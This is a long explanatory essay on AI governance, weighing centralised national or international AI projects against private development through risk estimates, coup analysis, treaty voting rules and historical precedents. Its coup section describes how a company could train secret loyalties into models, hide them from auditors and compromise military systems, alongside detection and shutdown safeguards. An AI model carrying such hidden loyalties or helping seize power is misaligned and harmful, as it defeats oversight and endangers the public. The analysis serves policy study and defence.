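The calculation assumes that the companies' models are equally capable, so that stealing one is as bad as stealing any other. The drop from 50 to 33 per cent already allows for a thief who tries harder against a single project, but the true difference could be much larger. Hadshar and Davidson expected China to see a national project as evidence that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. According to a reply from their side, the companies need only be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. By the reply's estimate, the government could protect between two and five projects at one of the top two levels of RAND's five-level security scale.

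Centralising development in one government project may do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing a model than to stop China, which is among the most capable and would have the strongest motive. Stopping weaker thieves would still be useful, because a criminal group with a stolen model may be harder to deter than a state.

### More chances to fail, or more chances to succeed

Another reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that each project is like a draw from an urn containing aligned and misaligned systems. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe that aligned ones cannot prevent, the safest policy is to have as few projects as possible. For example, if each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of building such a system, five projects have about a 23 per cent chance of building at least one.

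The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. The commenter gave several reasons to think so, including how easily people die and how often terrorists succeed. If so, having an aligned system three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one provides little protection.

Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer by sharing an alignment method, producing convincing evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking, or showing that careful development can be profitable. Five projects would give five chances of this happening. The commenter thought these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

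Davidson thought the good project would probably matter more for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending civilisation. So the case for centralising gets stronger as the systems get more dangerous, which is also when a government would find it hardest to merge the companies in an orderly way. In a later exchange, the defender of multiple projects had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

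All this assumes that whoever runs the single project is at least as careful as the companies. One commenter abandoned a draft of a similar comparison after deciding that the Trump administration would put someone in charge who did not care about the dangers.

### Power over everyone else

Competing companies employ people with the skill and motive to expose their rivals' misconduct. A single project would face no such scrutiny, and its customers would have no other supplier. One commenter expected it to charge monopoly prices for its AI. One author thought it might, even worse, sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best ones to strengthen its own position. The project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, because the president's attention is limited.

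A well-designed project could have rules against all this. Hadshar and Davidson wanted such rules but did not trust them to last. A company that stops selling its best products loses customers to competitors, but a monopoly that does the same only breaks a policy, which it may be powerful enough to rewrite. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

The most interesting attempt is a proposal in the comments for a "Pre-Training Project", which alone would train new base models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could also do the further training those two jobs require, including making AI agents that help with research, but the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt the models for particular uses, check that those uses were safe, and sell access to the public. The project could not set consumer prices,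 lobby politicians or use AI to shape public opinion. Western companies would stop competing to train the largest model but would still compete for customers.

For a developer, this would be a partial transfer, because it would give up training but keep its customers. The proposal's weakness is that the project would hold the most capable models and AI agents able to improve them, with only its monitors to prevent the forbidden uses. A government could use the models for surveillance without selling them to anybody. The proposal would also do nothing about racing with other countries. Its author accepted that more work was needed to show that the limits would hold.

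Hadshar and Davidson also suggested ways to keep several projects without letting one of them dominate. The leader could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power, after adjusting for better methods. This would limit the leader's advantage, but every buyer of the weights would be another place to steal them from.

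*AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately presents only the worries about centralisation, acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the choice between the two arrangements. A commenter added that the details are worth working on because a president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralise, but would leave the design to officials who have more time to listen.

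### How officials or executives could seize power

The worst result of concentrated power would be a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about a report he wrote with Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on his own office. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but executive coups are less so. Davidson cites Venezuela as a healthy democracy that became authoritarian this way.

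Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, a small part of the army can get the rest to join. But the new rulers still have to run the country. In Ghana, officers who took power eventually handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied.

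AI could free a ruler from depending on officials and soldiers. An official who refuses to carry out illegal surveillance can be a serious obstacle, but not if an AI system can do the official's job. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, which makes it very hard for a president to use them against it. But existing law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thought a coup might succeed if a tenth of the systems obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

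Control of the best AI would also help a president in the political struggle that comes before an executive coup. A president who could deny that AI to judges, legislators and the opposition would get much better strategic advice than they did.

The heads of an AI company could attempt something similar. They already have exclusive access to the best models, but nobody would knowingly give them an army. They would have to train a secret loyalty into models that other people use, and hide it from customers, auditors and most of their own staff. If someone invented a better test five years later and ran it on an old copy of the model, they would discover the plot. The military would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's AI would have to compromise each one while contractors and security officers looked for such interference. A head of state, by contrast, can do much of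 the work openly and claim legal authority for every step.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". To explain it, he supposed that a coup needs two unlikely steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which gives 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because both a company and a president might try.

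### Which holder is more dangerous

A state with the system is more dangerous than a company with it, because the state already has an army and police. But companies currently face very few checks on what they do with their models internally. Davidson thought the status quo was so poor that a centralised project designed to prevent coups could be an improvement, but that several regulated projects would be safer still.

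One argument for having several companies rather than one government project is that companies can check each other. Each could use its own AI to search another's models for secret loyalties. The armed forces could buy from two companies, letting one company's system operate a robot and giving the other's the power to shut it down. A conspirator would then have to corrupt two systems that different people had built by different methods.

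In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks China's Communist Party as the most likely to use AI to seize power, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies and AI companies. He runs an AI company, so he has an interest in this ranking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons, and that there is no predictable balance of power between these companies and the US government.

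A transfer can weaken the checks that a company and the government place on each other. While a company holds the weights, a president who wants to misuse them must first get the company to cooperate, and its staff can refuse or tell the press. The company has to worry about prosecutors and regulators. A full handover to officials close to the president removes the company's check on the president, and it weakens regulation because the government would be regulating itself. A transfer to a body that answers to Congress and the courts would do less damage, as would one that left a second developer outside the project.

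### The case against secret development

Secrecy would make abuse much easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, once thought that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless, and the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

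He also admits that he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough. He had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between publishing the weights and hiding everything. His compromise would let the public know what the latest systems can do, and watch and criticise the people making the hardest decisions. Outside scientists would do alignment research on the newest models and look for flaws in the developer's argument that they were safe. The weights would be kept secured so that terrorists could not use them.

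A reader asked Kokotajlo about domestic competitors, which do not spy on each other as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, and so might learn of a breakthrough only if the company announces it. This objection is fair while there are several companies, but much weaker if there is only one Western project. A national project would therefore have less excuse for secrecy than a private company, though governments are usually more secretive. A developer negotiating a transfer could make continued outside access to the models one of its published conditions.

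### How a rival state might respond

If China or another rival saw an American project pulling ahead, it could accept the American lead, seek an agreement before the project deployed its system, or turn to coercion.

A country that acquiesced would be accepting a permanent American advantage. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on many countries doing this, giving up building superintelligence in exchange for its benefits. Britain accepted a junior role in 1943, but it was a wartime ally, and it built its own bomb once the partnership failed. A rival might also acquiesce by mistake if it realized too late that the technology mattered.

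Davidson's work on coups suggests that centralising would make acquiescence less attractive to other countries. While several American companies compete to sell AI abroad, prices stay lower and many influential Americans are committed to trade and alliances. A ruler in sole control of the only project could set whatever terms he liked, and other countries would depend on his goodwill.

The leader and its rival would have to reach an agreement before deployment, because afterwards the rival would have little to bargain with. The leader might want one too if it was unsure that its system was safe, or feared an attack. The obstacle is that neither side can easily see what the other is doing. According to Lawfare, the *AI 2040* plan, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, proposes to remove this obstacle through extreme openness between the two countries about their AI research. Only governments could make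 such an agreement, so a developer has a good reason to involve its government early, though the government would not need the weights to negotiate.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "US National Project" scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take unilateral control of AI development around the world. For this to end well, the project would have to stay ahead, protect its model weights, align its system under great time pressure and avoid a war. The government would then have to refrain from abusing more power than any government has ever had. Barnett and Scher prefer building the means for an international halt.

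A rival that expected the United States to seek this kind of control would have a strong motive to strike first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one of them dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI partly because the idea rests on the assumption that rivals would accept losing.

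The threat of sabotage might persuade both sides to go slowly, but it is a much less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Everybody would notice a nuclear attack, but a decisive improvement in an AI model might come from a discovery by a few researchers, which no satellite could detect. States that cannot see each other's progress may attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Sabotage also only delays a project, since the victim can rebuild and will probably hide the next data centre better.

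A single national project would be the obvious target for an attack, and if it put most of its computers on a few sites, an attacker could stop the whole Western effort by disabling them. Several companies with scattered data centres would be harder to disable, though they could still be attacked. Chinese leaders could believe that a company was after money, but they would find that hard to believe of a project Congress had funded to win a race.

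### How much a lead is worth

Many supporters of a national project want a group of democracies to reach powerful AI first. Amodei described a version of this, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and would share its benefits with a growing number of countries in return for support.

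Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked this strategy the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He expected that nobody would be able to control the first AGI, so both sides would lose as soon as either built it, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thought researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies, and to allow AI tools that people can control but not AGI. He argued that neither government would have to trust the other to begin, because neither wants to lose power to a machine.

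Defenders of the entente reply that an autocracy may not stop, and that a lead gives a careful country time for safety work. They disagree with Tegmark mostly about how hard alignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, so they could reasonably care a great deal about who wins, while someone who puts it at 80 per cent has much less reason to care.

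Even if the defenders are right about alignment, a lead helps only if it lasts longer than the safety work takes. The gap between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models, which were Chinese, were roughly three months behind the best closed models available to the public. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their true lead is probably longer. But the company in Karnofsky's example needed at least another year to make its system safe. A US project in that position with a six-month lead would have to finish in half the time, persuade China to wait, or let China catch up.

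A lead this short also weakens the argument that a single Western project would mean taking the risk only once. If anyone can download a comparable model within months, many other people could still take the same risk even if every American company but one were closed.

### A worked example

A developer deciding whether to transfer its system could try adding up the risks. The numbers below are invented to show how such a calculation works. Each is the chance of a permanent catastrophe from one cause. The example treats the causes as mutually exclusive so that the chances can be added.

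Suppose that if the company keeps its system, alongside regulated competitors, the chance of catastrophe is 16 per cent: 8 from misalignment, 3 from theft, 4 from a seizure of power and 1 from war.

Transferring the system to a national project cuts the risk from theft to 2 per cent but raises the risk of a seizure of power to 5 per cent. The other two risks depend on how the rival reacts. If the rival does not speed up its own programme, the risk is 4 per cent from misalignment and 1 per cent from war. If it does, the US project has to hurry, and these risks rise to 10 and 3 per cent. The developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival speeds up, so the expected risk is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 per cent from misalignment and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 per cent from war.

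| Cause of catastrophe (illustrative, per cent) | Company keeps control | Transfer | Transfer, more abuse | Transfer, rival more likely to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Theft | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Seizure of power | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| War | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Total | 16.0 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

On the original assumptions, the developer should transfer the system. It should keep the system if the risk of a seizure of power is 6 per cent instead of 5, or if the chance that the rival speeds up is 55 per cent instead of 40. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely, and Davidson's 10 per cent for a coup could easily be wrong by much more than one percentage point.

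The table also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks that a dictatorship is half as bad as human extinction, and that the table's other catastrophes are as bad as extinction, would halve the figures for a seizure of power. Even with the higher risk of abuse, the weighted risk would then be 13.2 per cent for handing the system over and 14 per cent for keeping control, so the developer should hand it over after all.

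Better forecasting is unlikely to settle a choice this close, but the developer can reduce some of the risks. Giving a second company the right to audit the project's models for secret loyalties might lower the risk of a seizure of power by one percentage point. An agreement with China before the handover might make a hostile reaction less likely. In this example, either measure could matter more than whether the developer transfers the system.

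## An international project or authority

A developer that does not trust any single government with its system could offer it to a body that several governments run together. That body could build the most capable AI itself, either replacing the companies or hiring them. It could instead license and inspect the companies that build AI, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Or it could take custody of a system a company has already built, by holding the weights and deciding who may run them.

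Custody is the closest of these to a handover, but most work on international control is about building or inspecting AI. The most detailed plan for a body that builds AI includes a method for storing model weights, and a custodian could use the same method.

### Forethought's proposal

That plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, which comes with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill gave specific numbers so that people could criticise them, and expected many to be wrong. He described the work as unfinished and did not plan to continue it. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he said he had since become more hesitant. He now thought it more likely that AI would speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve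 alignment.

MacAskill compared an international project, led by democracies and including the United States, with three alternatives. It would make a dictatorship less likely than a US government project would, because no country could control the system alone. It would also be more legitimate, and pooled resources might give it a longer lead, with more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous weapons. But it would be more bureaucratic, so it might fall behind or make a fatal mistake, and it would have more people and places to protect from spies.

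Compared with regulated private companies, a project with a monopoly would reduce racing and get better security from governments, but it would also reduce innovation and concentrate power. A project led by the United Nations would have a better claim to represent the world, and China would be more likely to join. But MacAskill thought it would be less feasible, more prone to Security Council deadlock, and likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments.

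His case against private control is mostly a case for centralisation, which his colleagues Hadshar and Davidson had tentatively opposed because it concentrates power. Dividing control among governments is meant to prevent that concentration, but its success depends on who the members are and how they vote.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to that supply, but MacAskill left it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He assumed that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

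Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation) unless the project approved them, which would require verifying that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill was unsure whether this is technically possible. A model that programs and reasons well about science already has most of the skills an AI researcher needs.

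The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. It would own the resulting models. A company that did not win a contract could keep its customers and sell smaller models, but it would need permission to train a successor to its best model. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares in the project and receive profits.

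The draft has no clause on models that companies trained before the treaty. Its limit applies to training, so a developer that already had transformative AI could keep the weights and keep running the model. A real treaty would have to provide for buying such a system or restricting its use. The case of an already trained system matters most to a developer considering a transfer.

MacAskill expected the United States to join only if it gained from doing so. The largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and partners could share that cost. They could also supply researchers and give American chip orders priority. If that failed, they could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. He admitted that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expected governments to behave differently once they believed that AGI was close.

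### Who could block what

Forethought's plan would allocate votes according to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that stay below the training limit and do not attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

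Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 2 per cent.

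| In favour | Share of votes (per cent) | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52.0 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Passes | Fails, 5.3 points short |
| All nine founders | 67.0 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85.0 | 1 | Passes | Fails, too few founders |
| Everybody except the United States | 48.0 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

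The United States can decide ordinary matters alone and can block anything. Any four of the other founders can block a major decision, even if the rest of the world supports it. The non-founders' combined 33 per cent is a third of a percentage point too little to do the same, but they could with the help of one smaller founder.

Most of the smaller founders' power comes from the rule that six founders must agree. That rule appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan, not in the draft treaty. Under the treaty's text, the vote in the fourth row of the table would pass. With 14.7 points from non-founders, the United States could override all eight of its partners, even to amend the treaty.

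The share sales create another problem, because companies' shares carry no votes. If the project counts only voting shares, each share a company buys increases the American fraction of the total. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds. Before the project sold any of the 23 points, the United States would have 52 of 77, which is already more than two-thirds. The draft also leaves unclear whether the shares for non-members in good standing carry votes. If they do not, companies would need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

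The allies would have a dependable veto only if the founders' rule were in the treaty itself. Even then, most of the eight rely on American military protection, and the United States would have ways to get the five votes it needed.

### Keeping the host from taking the system

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, which could make it easier for the country to ignore a vote it lost. MacAskill's plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It also encrypts the weights and divides them among the founders, so that nobody can unlock them unless six of the nine agree.

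One method he suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key in a polynomial curve. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. If the polynomial has degree five, any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who conspire learn nothing about the key.

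A custodian could use the same method for a system that a company had already built. The company would encrypt the weights, give each of several governments a piece of the key, and delete its own copies, though it could not prove that it had deleted them all. Its home government would also have to allow the transfer, since a state can forbid a company to send a model abroad.

The method protects weights in storage, but somebody must decrypt them inside a data centre to run the model. Whoever controls the building could then copy them, unless the chips prevent it. Kill switches would not help after that, since destroying the computers would not destroy a copy held elsewhere.

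MacAskill also doubted that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. A milder version in Forethought's footnotes gives each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy only that share. If another founder destroyed its chips, the project would suffer, but the United States would keep its own and could carry on alone.

### The satellite consortium behind the plan

MacAskill's model was Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Hadshar trace it to 1960, when AT&T, which dominated American telephony, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The government feared a monopoly that served only rich countries, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space. In 1962 Congress created a private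 company, COMSAT, to build a system with other countries. Half of COMSAT's shares went to telephone carriers such as AT&T and half to the public.

AT&T was in a similar position to an AI developer today. It had done some of the most important early research, but it lost the chance to run the system. As compensation, it received a right to invest in the company that replaced it.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964. Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States had 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the requirement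 fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. By then Intelsat had done what its founders wanted. It had launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, and the rival that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competitors had eroded its business and the Cold War had ended.

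The later dilution is the part least likely to happen again with AGI. In 1964 the allies expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they could accept poor terms and wait. An AI lead might grow instead. MacAskill's treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but does not specify what happens if the members cannot agree on them. A country that had controlled superintelligence for five years would have little reason to offer its partners better terms.

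Military use is also harder to separate from civilian use with AI than it was with satellites. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret communications while Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, but the same AI model can do both civilian and military work. MacAskill's treaty aims to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" but does not ban military ones, so the members would have to decide case by case which to allow.

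Governments also had a stronger position in 1964. They paid for much of the satellite research, and the US government owned all the American rockets. Today private companies own almost all the specialised chips. But the allies have more to bargain with than they did then, because the United States could not build advanced AI without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Hadshar and MacAskill thought this might get the allies better terms but slow the negotiations.

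### MAGIC and "CERN for AI"

Forethought's project would go faster than the companies so that it could slow down later. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body that would go slowly from the start. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and make them more capable only after proving them safe. If it could not prove they were safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

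Signatories would require cloud computing companies to refuse any outside training run above a set size, and would restrict chip exports to countries that did not comply. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's. That limit is now out of date, because in 2024 Meta published the weights of a model trained with nearly 40 times as much computation, and a ban would not remove the existing copies.

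Companies could still sell narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, but would lose their most advanced work. Researchers who moved to MAGIC would accept monitoring of their private lives, the threat of prison for leaking secrets, and a ban on similar work elsewhere after they left. The site would have to be neutral, and the paper's example is Singapore. A single site would be more valuable for its host to seize than the scattered atomic plants of the 1946 plan, though the paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

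Hausenloy and his co-authors acknowledged other weaknesses. Better algorithms would let people train dangerous models below the limit, and one central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing ones. Wide membership would make secrets harder to keep. They set aside the question of political feasibility. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a route to democratic oversight of AI, but the original paper has no voting rule that would produce such oversight.

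"CERN for AI" is a much looser idea. Hassabis uses it to mean scientists taking the last steps to AGI together, while others mean a shared laboratory that studies only safety. The real CERN is a poor model for a monopoly or a secret project. Each member state has one vote on its council, and its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN's giant particle collider is unique because it costs so much, not because a treaty forbids others to build one.

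A CERN for AI would start far behind the companies that already own the computers it would need, unless governments closed or absorbed those companies. It also could not publish everything without making dangerous methods available to everyone. If the project kept secrets and governments banned its competitors, it would have little in common with CERN beyond public money and an international staff.

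Another version would leave out the two leading countries, the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would build its own advanced AI to depend less on them, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. The partnership would start from a weak position. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). MacAskill saw an "Airbus for AGI" mainly as a threat that might persuade the United States to share control.

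### If the first project became a world government

The voting rules would matter far more if the project ended up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how that could happen. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then quickly produces superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would then decide what happened next, including whether to give the power back.

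An AI project could become a world government only if alignment works, progress is fast and concentrated in that project, and nobody intervenes in time. The paper treats this as speculative but possible. It considers a private company the least likely to become one, because its host state can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project only by threatening war or cutting off its chips. A coalition would be harder still to restrain, since it would include many of the countries able to make such threats.

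Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition, because the other members can resist one that turns authoritarian. This protects people in the member countries better than people elsewhere. The nine founders in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, roughly 9 per cent of humanity. Countries in good standing would share a 10 per cent stake, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would get about 1 per cent of the total. New Zealand, a founder with about 5 million, would get nearly twice as much if the smaller founders split their shares evenly.

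MacAskill himself called the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thought the United States would accept nothing more equal. The paper on world government adds two other arguments. The first is that moving from a single ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including the whole world would multiply it by only another ten or so. This assumes that only the multiple matters, and the more than seven billion people left out would have good reason to object. The second cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries. These results are some reason to fear a worldwide vote, but they don't justify the members deciding for people who never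 consented.

One country, one vote would not be fair either, because it would give the citizens of small states far more power than those of large ones. The paper also rejects one person, one vote, because AI might allow populations to grow very fast, perhaps by adding digital citizens, and a country could then take control by growing faster than the rest. The paper recommends fixed, weighted votes under an agreement that expires, but acknowledges that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion.

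Excluded countries would receive shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, and a country that lost its benefits unfairly would have nobody to appeal to.

### Delay and leaks

Intelsat's founders took two years to get from an act of Congress to a signed agreement, which Forethought considers fast. In Karnofsky's scenario, the fictional company Magma might have only six months, so a treaty that began with a company's warning would probably come too late.

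To save time, MacAskill proposed starting with few members and temporary terms, and letting the United States make everyday decisions. These features also make the project less international, so it loses some legitimacy. Another note in Forethought's series instead proposes that when AI crosses an agreed threshold of capability, the United States pause its most advanced development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is short, given that the American consultants of 1946 took longer just to draft a proposal, with no foreign governments involved.

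More partners also mean more ways for secrets to leak. One reply, made in a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, was that the project could limit its membership, demand strong security from its contractors, and give members encrypted pieces of the weights instead of the whole model. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build their own AI. These security measures protect the weights better than they protect knowledge of how to train them, which researchers carry in their heads. Hausenloy and colleagues found the Manhattan Project reassuring because its roughly 130,000 workers kept it secret from the American public, though not from Soviet spies.

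The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought another model more practical if AGI is close. His proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development with companies, encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them, strengthen their corporate governance and reduce the risk that a state expropriates them. This needs no new laboratory and could start at once. It would spread the profits more widely than private control does now, though mostly among people with money to invest. The companies would keep the AI system, so the authority to stop a dangerous one would still have to come from government rules, which Bostrom assumes would be in place.

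### Plan A and disputes between governments

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, includes China from the beginning and does not have governments build anything. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and then move the chips to data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that this would cover at least 98.5 per cent of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become a decisive threat.

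*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes that companies keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling set by governments. The governments would raise the ceiling together, then hold it for several years once AI matched the best human minds. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and everybody could check the results. To deter cheating, each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

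This is a partial transfer for a developer, which would keep its weights, staff and customers but lose the right to decide where it trains and how capable its next model may be. Other countries would get benefits and data centres but almost no voting power. The plan's last and largest transfer would be to AI systems. Around 2040, if alignment had succeeded, governments would give them control of such things as nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide policy.

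A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would survive that long. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take them over, and that one that did not would have no reason to make a deal with China.

A more damaging criticism is that the AI Futures Project's Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. One critic pointed out that each government could cripple the other's economy by destroying its computers, but that the plan includes no steps for them to take first. In the scenario, a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, judges whether a training method is unsafe. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the sign of a dangerous AI might be disagreement among a panel of experts. The critic also suspected that a country whose economy depended less on AI might destroy everybody's chips to gain an advantage.

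Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought that openness plus mutual vulnerability would still be a large improvement on the present. He may be right, but his reply does not supply the missing structure. MacAskill could write a precise voting rule because he left China out of the founding group, and nobody has yet written one that both the United States and China would be likely to sign.

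Another commenter objected that governments able to carry out Plan A could just as easily carry out a version that gave them more power. Kokotajlo answered that a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, is much less dangerous than one dictator.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit dangerous research and the size of training runs until development can proceed safely. Existing AI would remain available. A company close to building transformative AI would have to stop before finishing the system, so it would have nothing to hand over.

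### What governments accepted in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of that period modest.

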